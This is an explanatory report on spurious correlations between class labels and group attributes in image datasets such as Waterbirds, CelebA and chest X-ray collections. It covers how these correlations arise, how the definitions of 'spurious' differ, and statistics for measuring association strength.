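# Spurious correlations between class labels and group attributes in image datasets: how they arise, how they are detected, and what they predict

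## What is a spurious correlation between a class label and a group attribute?

An image classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort pictures into categories. In many training sets, the category is correlated with something that is not part of the task, such as the scenery behind an animal, the scanner that took an X-ray, or the sex of the person in a photograph. Researchers call this a spurious correlation. A classifier can learn to recognise the scenery instead of the animal, do well on pictures like those in its training set, and then fail on pictures where the animal appears in different scenery.

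The standard example is Waterbirds, a training set of 4,795 images that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The same paper also tests models on CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs, where the task is to classify a person's hair as blond or not. The supplement to *ExMap* (2024), a method for making classifiers robust when the attribute is not recorded, gives the full counts for both training sets.

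| Waterbirds | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

| CelebA | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Not blond | 71,629 | 66,874 |
| Blond | 22,880 | 1,387 |

The rows are the class labels, the categories a classifier learns to predict. The columns are the values of a group attribute, a property of the image or the person in it other than the label. A subgroup is a whole column, such as all photographs of women, and a cell is a single entry, such as blond men. Much of the literature calls a cell a "group", which is easy to confuse with a column. Blond men, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water are minority cells, which break the usual pairing of label and attribute and hold few images.

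Sagawa and colleagues chose how often each class of bird in the Waterbirds dataset appears on each background. They used the pixel-level outlines in an existing bird dataset to cut the birds out of the photographs, then pasted them onto water scenes (ocean or lake) or land scenes (bamboo or broadleaf forest) from a second collection. They labeled seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses and mallards, as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, they put 95% of each class on the matching background and 5% on the other.

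The imbalance in CelebA was already present in the photographs and the hair and sex labels that came with them, rather than set by researchers. The sex label needs some caution because it records a binary gender perceived by an outside annotator, as Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun point out in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024). They argue that researchers should stop using CelebA as a benchmark, but it is still in use. *HSFM* (2026), which presents a training method, includes the hair-colour task, with blond men as the clear minority cell.

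Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, adjusts a model to minimise its average error over all training images. Each image has equal weight, so a cell counts in proportion to its size. The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of Waterbirds, and the blond men make up 0.9% of CelebA. A model could misclassify every image in one of these cells and still be right on about 99% of its training images. Researchers therefore also measure worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy in any cell. The ordinarily trained models of Sagawa and colleagues averaged above 94% on test images in both tasks, but their accuracy in the worst cell was 60% on Waterbirds and 41% on CelebA.

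The accuracy of the lowest-scoring cell is less reliable when that cell has few test images. Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds images by pasting birds onto backgrounds, so they could split each class evenly between the two backgrounds in the test set (2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each). When they reported average accuracy, they weighted the cells by their shares of the training set. They could not balance CelebA in this way. Its test set has 180 blond men, so one photograph changes that cell's accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

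### Correlation, use and harm

A correlation between a class label and a group attribute is a property of the data that can be measured by counting examples. People often confuse it with a model's use of the correlation or with harm to a subgroup. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, defines a label y and an attribute value a as correlated when P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y), that is, when knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. The same definition applies to images. In the CelebA training set, 15% of all faces are blond, compared with 24% of the women and 2% of the men. Two proportions in a finite dataset are almost never exactly equal, so the condition is very easy to meet, and in practice one also needs a statistic for the strength of the association.

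An attribute can correlate with the label without a model using it. In the formal setup of *UNMASK*, the attributes that a trained classifier relies on are a subset of those that correlate with the label, and the subset may be small. Bell and colleagues built a dataset, Animals vs. Plants, on which this subset is probably close to empty. The class label is animal or plant, and the attribute is whether the photograph was taken in Asia or Europe. Each cell has exactly as many images as the corresponding cell in Waterbirds, so any statistic that uses only the cell counts is the same for both datasets. But when Bell and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to the image features of a standard pretrained network, the classifiers separated animals from plants well and Asia from Europe no better than chance. A model using those features therefore probably could not rely on the region, although a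 network that went on training might still find regional cues that a linear classifier misses. Bell and colleagues also give a simpler example, in which the colour of a digit correlates with its label but the model receives only greyscale images.

When a trained model does base its predictions on a spuriously correlated attribute, that attribute is a shortcut.

Using a spurious feature does not always harm a model's performance. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that regression models face a trade-off between how much they pick up the spurious feature and how large their test error is, which implies that the feature can improve performance on new data resembling the training set. In Waterbirds, a classifier that ignored the birds and labeled everything on water a waterbird and everything on land a landbird would be right on 95% of the training images. Its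 errors would be on the 240 images that show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water, and its error rate would rise if new data contained a larger share of such images.

An accuracy gap, meaning a difference in accuracy between subgroups or between cells, also does not prove that a shortcut is at work. On Animals vs. Plants, where region was unreadable, the four cells' accuracies after ordinary training still had a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, about half the 12.7 on Waterbirds. The dataset copies Waterbirds' shortage of one class, which alone may explain much of the spread. Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world, is a more serious case. Earlier work had found that vision models do significantly worse on its images from non-Western regions, but Bell and colleagues estimated that little of the dataset's difficulty comes from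 a spurious correlation with region. They ask whether methods for removing spurious correlations are the right tool for that problem.

### What makes a correlation spurious?

The oldest definition comes from statistics, where a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, meaning that two things occur together by chance or because a third thing causes both. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night. Both depend on the phase of the moon, and changing the tide would not brighten the sky. But the relation is stable, so a model that predicted tides from moonlight would do fairly well even though the correlation is spurious in this sense. The causal test is also hard to apply to photographs, because the usual way to establish a cause is to change one thing and observe the other, and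 a dataset is a fixed record.

Machine learning researchers have mostly used criteria other than causation. Bell and Wang collected 287 papers on spurious correlations, spurious features and shortcuts, and coded the reasons given in each for objecting to a correlation. Only 12 papers (4%) relied on a causal definition. The most common reason, found in 126 papers (44%), was that the correlation does not generalise to unseen data. Other reasons were that the attribute is not relevant to the task (104 papers, 36%), that using it does harm (80, 28%), and that a human would not use it (53, 18%). Some papers gave more than one reason. Many of the papers define the term loosely, so the coding took a good deal of interpretation and small differences between these percentages do not mean much, but the causal definition was clearly rare.

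Researchers most often call a correlation spurious because it tends to change when real-world data shift, the reason Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) give in their survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*. Sagawa and colleagues similarly describe "misleading heuristics" that work for most training examples but do not always hold. But Bell and Wang argue that no correlation holds in every conceivable population. This criterion is therefore meaningless until someone specifies which population the model has to handle, and researchers rarely do. Whether a correlation counts as spurious can depend on whether the new images come from another city or another continent.

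Defining spurious correlations by relevance to the task avoids this difficulty but creates another. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey that tries to unify the field's vocabulary, starts from the set of input features that are relevant to solving the task in the intended way. It counts a correlation between the label and any feature outside that set as spurious, so even a perfect correlation can be spurious. This differs from the formal definition of Ye and colleagues, which requires the attribute to be non-predictive of the label. The difficulty with the survey's definition is that a training set contains only images and labels, which don't specify the intended way to infer one from the other. For example, Bell and Wang discuss a picture from ImageNet, a well-known classification dataset, that is labeled "tench" and shows a person posing with a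 fish. The fish is the relevant part and the angler is background only because of the choice of labels.

Defining a correlation as spurious when relying on it causes harm is most natural where the attribute is demographic, but people who use this definition disagree about what counts as harm. Some object to any reliance on a sensitive attribute such as sex, while others object only when the reliance demeans people or makes the model work worse for them. For example, Bell and Wang say that researchers call the correlation between hair colour and sex in CelebA spurious because sex is a sensitive attribute, but add that this correlation is unlikely to cause significant representational harm.

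A blatant case is spurious under every definition. Bell and Wang give the example of a pneumonia-detection network that learned to use the position of a metal token, which technicians place on the patient before taking a chest X-ray, because the position differs slightly between hospitals. The token does not cause pneumonia, its position is useless at a new hospital, it plays no part in diagnosis, and relying on it could hurt patients.

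The background in Waterbirds is different, because it shows habitat, which birdwatchers use to identify birds. All About Birds' *Building Skills*, a guide from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, lists habitat as one of four keys to identifying a bird, alongside size and shape, colour pattern and behaviour. *Four Keys to Bird Identification* (2009), also from All About Birds, advises beginners to narrow down the list by considering where they are, since many birds are choosy about habitat.

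Suppose someone builds a phone app to tell walkers whether a bird is a waterbird. On the causal account, the background is spurious because a gull in a forest is still a gull, and the bird's own characteristics determine both its label and where it lives. On the deployment account, the background is a good cue as long as walkers photograph wild birds in their usual places, but it becomes spurious when a wildlife hospital starts using the app indoors. On the harm account, there is little to object to either way. On the task account, whether the background is spurious depends on what the builder says the app is meant to do. If the job is to identify birds as a birdwatcher would, habitat is fair evidence. *Navigating Shortcuts* notes that if the task were to classify by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's own features would be spurious. Sagawa and colleagues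 wanted a model that recognises the bird itself, and for that purpose the background is spurious.

Following the task account, this report defines a spurious correlation as a statistical association in a dataset, between a class label and a group attribute, that the intended task does not allow a model to use. Anyone can apply this definition to a dataset before training a model on it. Whether a model will learn to use the attribute, and whether anyone will be worse off, are separate questions that require evidence. Under this definition, whether a correlation counts as spurious depends on the stated task, and people may reasonably disagree about what the task is.

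The same problem has other common names. Ye and colleagues list shortcuts, dataset biases, group robustness and simplicity bias. *Navigating Shortcuts* adds confounders and "Clever Hans behaviour", named after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was actually responding to its questioners' faces.

The definition also resolves a disagreement over CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues treat sex as spuriously correlated with hair colour in the full training set. Goel, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Model Patching*, evidently did not. They kept only 4,054 of the 71,629 non-blond women and wrote that this change "introduces a spurious correlation". Their view is understandable, because in the full set, guessing "blond" for every woman and "not blond" for every man is right only 55% of the time, compared with 85% for guessing "not blond" for everyone. After the cut, the same guess from sex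 is right 94% of the time. It is right 98% of the time in a more skewed version in *HSFM*, which has 5,000 images each of blond women and non-blond men, and 100 each of blond men and non-blond women. But even in the full set, 94% of the blond people are women, and a person's sex is not part of what the hair-colour label means. The correlation is therefore spurious in all three versions, though much weaker in the full set.

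## How do these correlations get into image datasets?

Some correlations between a class and an attribute exist in the world before anyone takes a picture. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls these world-induced and gives the example of waterbirds spending more of their time on water. Others are sampling-induced, meaning they appear only because of how people put the dataset together. If every waterbird picture carried a photographer's signature and no landbird picture did, the signature would predict the label in that dataset but probably nowhere else.

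### Photographers and search engines

These correlations arise from how people take photographs and how dataset builders select them. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, distinguish selection bias, such as a preference for whatever a keyword search returns, from capture bias, the habit of photographing an object in similar ways. In both cases, the class affects how people photograph or search for an object, which in turn affects the background, the pose and what else appears in the image. For example, tench in ImageNet often appear with people because anglers like to pose with their catch.

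Torralba and Efros compared images of cars from five datasets, cropped to show only the car. The Caltech-101 images were strongly skewed toward side views and the ImageNet images toward racing cars, while the cars in LabelMe were often partly hidden by small objects. A classifier trained on the crops identified the source dataset 61% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Such a skew becomes a label-attribute correlation when it affects one class more than the others. In a dataset full of racing cars, for example, a race track would be good evidence for the label "car".

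The correlation also depends on what the other classes contain, because a cue that separates cars from the other images in one dataset may not separate them from a wider range of images. Torralba and Efros trained detectors on six datasets, then tested each detector on positive images from its own dataset and negative images from all six. For three of the datasets, performance fell by about 20%, apparently because the detectors confused some of the unfamiliar negatives with the object.

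### Pooled sources

Medical datasets often combine images from several hospitals, each with its own scanners, habits and mix of patients. Because the hospital affects both the class mix and the look of the images, the label becomes correlated with the look of the image.

In the most extreme case, each class comes from a different source. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt the kind of dataset that several teams had used to train COVID-19 detectors. The 408 positive X-rays came from a public collection of figures in scientific papers and other online images, and the negatives came from ChestX-ray14, a set of 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly.

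The resulting models did well on new images from the same two sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. DeGrave and colleagues found that the models were using laterality markers, the letters technicians place in the picture to show left and right, which differed in style between the sources. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image shifted the predictions in the expected direction, and by more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Since the lungs were unchanged, this is good evidence that the models used the markers.

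Drawing both classes from similar places did not solve the problem. DeGrave and colleagues also trained models on positives and negatives from the same Spanish region, and these models still did well on internal test images and poorly on external ones.

### Can a network tell where an image came from?

Pooling images from different sources is risky only if a network can tell which source an image came from. Torralba and Efros tested this with a game called Name That Dataset. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 images from each of twelve datasets, and it identified the source of new images 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing.

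Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game of guessing which dataset an image came from, using modern neural networks and three much larger web collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp. Their network was right on 84.7% of new images, where guessing at random would give 33.3%. Twenty machine learning researchers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. Even a tiny network with 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. As a control, Liu and He split YFCC at random into three pretend datasets. Networks could memorise which dataset each training image belonged to, but did no better than chance on new images. The networks therefore succeeded on YFCC, CC and DataComp because those datasets differ from one another.

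Researchers disagree about what those differences are. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) trained new classifiers on reduced versions of the images. A classifier trained on one-sentence captions written by another model reached 63.8% accuracy, and one trained on only the average colour of each image reached 48.5%, largely because YFCC is darker than the other two datasets. Zeng, Yin and Liu concluded that differences in content matter a great deal. But in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) argue that much of the signal comes from image resolution. The datasets' images had different original sizes, and resizing them all to one size leaves traces. When Saleknia and Sabokrou gave trained classifiers 1,000 meaningless textures at 100 × 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, the classifiers assigned between 746 and 831 of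 them to DataComp.

When Saleknia and Sabokrou then grouped the images by content without using the dataset labels, the groups matched the datasets only 47% of the time. They take this as evidence that the datasets have nearly the same content. That conclusion is too strong, because an ordinary classifier trained on the same features still identified the source 67% of the time. The 47% result shows only that the images differ more in other ways than by source. Both resolution and content seem to indicate which dataset an image came from. The dispute matters little to someone pooling datasets, because a network can use either.

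The trace is even stronger in chest X-rays. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to identify which of four hospital datasets an X-ray came from, using only a small square from the middle of the image. With an 8 × 8 pixel square, a network picked the right dataset 73% of the time and separated one pair of datasets from the other pair 99.6% of the time. The internal features of networks trained only to detect disease also distinguished the hospitals almost perfectly, including hospitals the networks had never seen in training.

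The same four datasets differ widely in how common each disease is. Edema, for example, appears in 26% of the X-rays in CheXpert, from California, and in 1.2% of those in PadChest, from Spain. Compton and colleagues trained models for nine labels on one hospital's data, added training data from a second hospital, and tested on both hospitals. Worst-group accuracy, where each group is a combination of hospital and label, fell in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though the test included the hospital that supplied the added images.

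In 37 of those 47 cases, accuracy rose in the cells where the hospital pointed to the right label and fell where it pointed to the wrong one. A model that had only become better at reading lungs should not lose accuracy in any cell, so this pattern suggests a shortcut. Compton and colleagues also discarded images until the disease was equally common in both hospitals. This improved worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 cases, but the balanced pair beat the single hospital in only 33 of them. The correlation therefore explains much of the damage but probably not all of it. Discarding images also leaves less data for training, and equal prevalence does not guarantee that hospital and label are unrelated once a model has seen the image.

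### Marks left by diagnosis and treatment

A pneumothorax is a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) explains that doctors often treat the condition with a chest drain, a flexible tube that lets the air out. Later X-rays show the tube, so a network that relies on it is detecting that a doctor has already diagnosed the disease.

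Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, give the counts for a public pneumothorax dataset that they had balanced to contain equal numbers of each class:

| | Drain | No drain |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1,753 | 626 |
| No pneumothorax | 266 | 2,113 |

Guessing from the drain alone would be right 81% of the time.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues discovered the problem in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) by having a radiologist look through a model's mistakes on ChestX-ray14. Many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the drains in the test set and found them in 80% of the pneumothorax cases. The model's overall AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive image above a random negative one, was 0.87,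 but it was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with drains and 0.77 for those without. The 0.77 is more important medically, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill, whereas a patient with a drain is already being treated. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports a similar but smaller difference on CheXpert, with an AUC of 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without.

Pneumothoraces with drains do not seem to be larger and easier to see, at least in Li and colleagues' dataset, where 77% of the smallest quarter of pneumothoraces had drains, compared with 71% of the largest quarter. This may be because the drains had already let out some of the air. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found more direct evidence that drains influence models, which were more confident of a pneumothorax when a drain was present, even in patients without a pneumothorax.

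The drain also affected a demographic comparison. In *Slicing Through Bias*, models detected pneumothorax significantly better in one sex than in the other when drains followed their natural distribution, but the difference was no longer significant after the data were balanced by drain. Someone who counted only men and women would have missed the drain, which was the attribute that mattered. CheXpert does not record drains, so *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) had to train a separate drain detector before studying the shortcut there.

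In photographs of skin lesions, rulers and surgical ink correlate with the diagnosis because doctors are more likely to measure or mark a lesion that worries them.

### Prevalence, presentation and annotation

Demographic attributes such as age and sex can become tied to a diagnosis in several other ways. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, sort them with a causal diagram. A disease produces visible signs in the image (X_Z) and usually a label (Y). An attribute such as age leaves its own traces in the image (X_A). The dataset is unbiased if those traces say nothing more about the label once the signs of disease are known:

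P(Y | X_Z, X_A) = P(Y | X_Z)

Jones and colleagues describe three ways this can fail. For each, they give one case where the model should use the attribute and one where it should not.

| Disparity | Chain | Legitimate case | Unfair case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | attribute → disease → label | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Unequal access to skin clinics distorts how common a disease appears in each racial group |
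| Presentation | attribute → visible signs ← disease | Breast cancer looks different in men and women | Some regions send patients for ultrasound later in the disease |
| Annotation | attribute → label ← disease | Doctors consider age when diagnosing osteoporosis | Software labels reports in one language less accurately |

Their rough test for telling the cases apart is whether the pathway would still exist in an unbiased setting where someone might use the model. Age will still be a risk factor for Alzheimer's disease at another hospital, but the software's trouble with one language may not occur there.

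Some conditions are mislabelled more often than others in MURA, a dataset of bone and joint X-rays labelled normal or abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report that, judged against a radiologist's review, the labels marked 92% of fractures as abnormal but only 60% of cases of degenerative joint disease. That disease is more common in older people, so the labels probably miss more abnormalities in older patients, although the review did not test this. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) deliberately introduce such errors to study how they affect models.

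The counts in a dataset cannot show which of these mechanisms produced them. Suppose a dataset contains X-rays of 1,000 men and 1,000 women:

| | Labelled ill | Labelled healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 800 |
| Women | 120 | 880 |

One possible explanation is that 20% of the men and 12% of the women are ill, and every label is correct. The causal graph is then sex → disease → label, and a model that finds fewer cases among women is right. Another is that 20% of both are ill, but the labellers missed 80 of the 200 cases among women. The graph is then sex → label ← disease, and a model that reproduces the labels will also miss ill women. Having an expert relabel some of the images could distinguish the two explanations, but collecting more data labelled the same way could not.

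In a set of 5,000 X-rays that Li and colleagues used to study enlarged hearts, patients with the condition were on average eight years older than those without it. Black patients made up 57% of those with the condition and 46% of those without it. The age difference is probably mostly medical. The racial difference could come from rates of illness, access to the hospital or how the X-rays were labelled, and the table doesn't show which.

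A presentation disparity can be harder still to notice, because it may not appear in the counts. If a disease is equally common in men and women and the labels are accurate, the table will show no correlation between disease and sex, even if the disease looks different in each sex. A model may still need information about the patient's sex to classify the image correctly. Checking the table for correlations therefore catches only some of the problems the scheme describes.

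### Selection on a common effect

Two things that are unrelated in the population can also become correlated in a dataset if both affect who gets into it. Statisticians call this selection on a common effect, or collider bias. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 younger and 1,000 older people, 100 people in each group have a malignant skin lesion and everyone else has a benign one. The local clinic photographs all the older people at routine check-ups. Younger people come only if a lesion worries them, so the clinic photographs all 100 with malignant lesions but only 100 of the 900 with benign ones. In the resulting dataset, half of the younger people have malignant lesions, compared with 10% of the older people.

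| | Malignant | Benign | Share malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, whole town | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Older, whole town | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Younger, photographed | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Older, photographed | 100 | 900 | 10% |

Age is unrelated to malignancy in the town, but among the photographs young skin strongly predicts it. This is because age and malignancy both affect whether a photograph is taken (age → photograph taken ← malignancy). A model trained on these images and offered to the whole town as a phone app would probably raise too many alarms about young people.

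The correlation arises because age changed the chance of being photographed only for people with benign lesions. If younger people with malignant lesions had also come in at one ninth of the rate of older people, the clinic would have had fewer young patients, but 10% of them would still have had malignant lesions.

### Chance

Chance alone can produce correlations in small cells. Suppose a coin toss had decided whether each land background in Waterbirds showed bamboo or broadleaf forest. The expected share with bamboo would be one half, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points among the 3,498 landbirds on land and 6.7 points among the 56 waterbirds on land. Among those 56, a split at least as uneven as 35 to 21 would occur about one time in twelve. Images have many other attributes, and with twenty independent ones of this kind, the chance that at least one would be that uneven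 is about 80%.

Collecting more images in the same way shrinks these chance correlations, but not the ones that come from how the images were collected or from the world itself.

### Why a random test split hides the problem

Researchers usually test a classifier on images that they set aside at random from the same collection. Each combination of label and attribute therefore makes up about the same share of the test set as of the training set, so a shortcut that works for most training images also works for most test images.

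If someone set aside a random fifth of the Waterbirds training images for testing, for example, those 959 images would include about 11 waterbirds on land and 37 landbirds on water. A classifier that looked only at the background would again be right about 95% of the time. A bigger test set would measure this misleading figure more precisely. Keeping all of a patient's images on one side of the split, as Compton and colleagues did, prevents a model from scoring well by recognising patients, but both sides still contain the same hospitals with the same mix of diseases.

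Breaking the results down by cell can reveal the shortcut if someone has recorded the attribute. The AUC of 0.87 for pneumothorax closely matched an earlier published result, and the weakness on patients without drains could be measured only after a radiologist had labelled the drains. Even with the source of each image recorded, this breakdown would have failed on the COVID-19 dataset, because the cells needed to reveal the shortcut were empty: there were no positive images from the American hospital and no negative ones from the online collection.

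Uneven labelling is worse, because the test labels contain the same errors as the training labels. A model that misses the same ill women as the labellers did is scored as correct. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, make a similar point about chest X-rays: if doctors underdiagnose some subgroups, it is hard even to assess whether a model is biased.

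Testing on data from another source is a stronger check. When Torralba and Efros trained car classifiers on one dataset and tested them on others, the average score fell from 53.4% to 27.5%, though some of that drop may reflect differences other than shortcuts. But an external test can miss a shortcut that works in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues found that their COVID-19 models relied partly on how patients were positioned, and that positioning also differed between positive and negative images in the Spanish data. Some of the models' performance on the Spanish data may therefore have come from positioning rather than signs of disease in the lungs.

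## How is the correlation measured when the attribute is known?

If the attribute is recorded for every image, measuring its correlation with the label starts with counting the images that have each combination of label and attribute value. These counts form a contingency table. Several statistics summarise such a table in one number, and they can rank the strength of two correlations in opposite orders, mostly because they treat rare classes differently.

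### Proportions and odds

The simplest approach is to compare the proportion of images with a given class label across groups. In the Waterbirds training set, 85% of the images with a water background show a waterbird, compared with 1.6% of those with a land background, a difference of 84 percentage points. In CelebA, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, a difference of 22 points.

The correlation can be measured by comparing how common a label is between attribute groups or how common an attribute is between classes, and the two can give different results. The first comparison matters more for a model that guesses the label from the attribute, while the second describes how the classes were put together. Using the second, about 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds appear on water, a difference of 90 points. Women make up 94% of blond people and 52% of everyone else, a difference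 of 43 points.

The odds ratio is the same in both directions. It multiplies the two cells on one diagonal of the table and divides by the product of the other two, so a value of 1 means no association:

Waterbirds: (3,498 × 1,057) / (184 × 56) ≈ 359

CelebA: (22,880 × 66,874) / (1,387 × 71,629) ≈ 15

Making a class rarer does not change the odds ratio. Deleting nine tenths of the waterbirds at random would leave it at about 359. But the odds ratio only works for two classes and two attribute values, and it becomes infinite when a minority cell is empty, as in the COVID-19 dataset whose two classes came from different sources.

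### Cramér's V

Cramér's V compares each count with the count one would expect if label and attribute were unrelated. The expected count is the row total times the column total, divided by the number of images. For waterbirds on land, this is 1,113 × 3,554 / 4,795 ≈ 825, while the actual count is 56. Squaring the difference in each cell, dividing by the expected count and adding up the results gives a statistic called χ² (chi-squared). Because χ² grows with the size of the dataset, V divides it by the number of images n:

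V = √(χ² / (n × min(r − 1, c − 1)))

Here r is the number of classes and c is the number of attribute values. V ranges from 0 (no association) to 1 (the strongest possible association). For Waterbirds, V is √(3,606 / 4,795) ≈ 0.87, and for CelebA it is √(15,366 / 162,770) ≈ 0.31. In a two-by-two table, V equals the absolute value of the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two variables coded as 0 and 1.

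V is lower when a class is rare. Deleting nine tenths of the waterbirds would lower V from 0.87 to 0.57, even though 95% of each class would still be on its usual background. Similarly, 15% of the people in CelebA are blond and 58% are women, so V would be only 0.36 even if every blond person were a woman. The actual value of 0.31 is close to that maximum, so calling the correlation moderate would be misleading.

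### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label:

I = Σ P(y, a) × log₂[P(y, a) / (P(y) × P(a))]

The sum is over all cells, and the result is in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The Waterbirds label has 0.78 bits of uncertainty, since most of the birds are landbirds, and knowing the background removes 0.54 bits of that uncertainty.

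Mutual information works for any number of classes, but it cannot exceed the uncertainty of the label, so it is low whenever one class is very rare. Deleting nine tenths of the waterbirds would reduce it from 0.54 to 0.10 bits. Dividing by the label's uncertainty partly corrects for this, because the same deletion would reduce the share of uncertainty that the attribute removes only from 69% to 54%.

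| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in the share of waterbirds or blond people | 84 points | 22 points |
| Odds ratio | 359 | 15 |
| Cramér's V | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| Mutual information | 0.54 bits | 0.08 bits |
| Share of label uncertainty removed | 69% | 14% |

### Which cell is responsible?

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) shows which cells of the table contribute to the association, which a single number for the whole table cannot. It is the logarithm in the formula above, calculated for one cell at a time. PMI is positive if the cell holds more images than expected under independence and negative if it holds fewer. Normalised PMI divides this value by −log₂ P(y, a), which limits it to the range from −1 to 1.

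| Cell | Actual | Expected | PMI (bits) | Normalised PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,729 | 0.36 | 0.79 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 953 | −2.37 | −0.50 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 825 | −3.88 | −0.60 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 288 | 1.88 | 0.86 |
| Not blond, women | 71,629 | 80,419 | −0.17 | −0.14 |
| Not blond, men | 66,874 | 58,084 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 14,090 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
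| Blond men | 1,387 | 10,177 | −2.88 | −0.42 |

The choice of measure matters most when there are thousands of labels to search. In *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth*, Aka, Burke and colleagues (2021) looked for labels associated with "man" or "woman" in Open Images, which has nearly 20,000 different labels. They computed each machine-generated label's association with "woman" and with "man", then ranked the labels by the difference.

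The rankings had little in common. Ranking by the difference in proportions put only common labels in the top 100, such as "Happiness" and "Fashion", and the rarest appeared on 6,104 images. Ranking by PMI favoured rare labels such as "Dido Flip", a hairstyle with 140 images. The difference between two PMI values is the logarithm of a ratio of proportions, which can become huge when a label appears with only one man. Ranking by normalised PMI put both rare and common labels near the top, with between 34 and 270,748 images each.

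Aka and colleagues recommend normalised PMI because it covers a wide range of label frequencies. It is a sensible choice for a first search, but the ranking can still be wrong, since a label with 34 images can reach the top by chance.

### Representational and stereotypical bias

A dataset can have equal numbers of men and women and still have a strong correlation between sex and label. AffectNet, a large collection of face photographs from internet searches, is a good example. Its images are labelled by emotion, and the counts below cover those labelled with one of six basic emotions or a neutral expression. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Heritage*, give the counts for its training set, using a computer model's guess of each person's apparent gender:

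| Emotion | Women | Men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 79,797 | 54,241 | 60% |
| Fear | 3,117 | 3,222 | 49% |
| Surprise | 6,439 | 7,588 | 46% |
| Disgust | 1,733 | 2,054 | 46% |
| Neutral | 33,708 | 40,858 | 45% |
| Sad | 11,175 | 14,156 | 44% |
| Angry | 6,962 | 17,803 | 28% |
| All | 142,931 | 139,922 | 50.5% |

Representational bias means that subgroups have unequal shares of the whole dataset, and stereotypical bias means that their shares differ from class to class. For gender, AffectNet has almost no representational bias but a good deal of stereotypical bias, with a Cramér's V of √(10,747 / 282,853) ≈ 0.19. The happy and angry classes account for 87% of the χ².

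Apparent race, by contrast, has a severe representational bias, because White people make up 68% of the images. But their share is fairly similar in every class, and V between race and emotion is only 0.04. Collecting more images of other races would fix the representational bias, while adding equal numbers of men and women would do little about the link between gender and anger.

The number of categories matters when comparing these two values. The gender table has two columns, so the formula divides its χ² only by n. The race table has seven rows and seven columns, so the formula also divides its χ² by 6. Without the division by 6, the value for race would be 0.10 rather than 0.04.

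V can be low for a rare class even when the difference in group shares is large. In AffectNet, the share of women is 25 points lower among angry faces than among all other faces, and 17 points higher among happy faces than among all other faces. Yet V is only 0.14 for angry faces against all others, compared with 0.17 for happy faces against all others, because happy faces make up 47% of the dataset and angry faces only 9%.

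### Do the statistics agree in practice?

Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2023), in *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias*, compared 17 statistics on 20 facial expression datasets chosen from 55 candidates. The datasets ranged from a few hundred images to nearly 300,000. Few of them included demographic information about the people pictured, so the researchers used a model to estimate apparent age, gender and race. They then checked whether the statistics ranked the datasets in the same order.

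The statistics for stereotypical bias, including V and two versions of mutual information, agreed closely, with a rank correlation of at least 0.91 between any two (1 means an identical order). Most of the statistics for representational bias also agreed, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. The exceptions were the number of groups present, which changes if someone adds a single image of a missing group, and the ratio of the smallest group to the largest.

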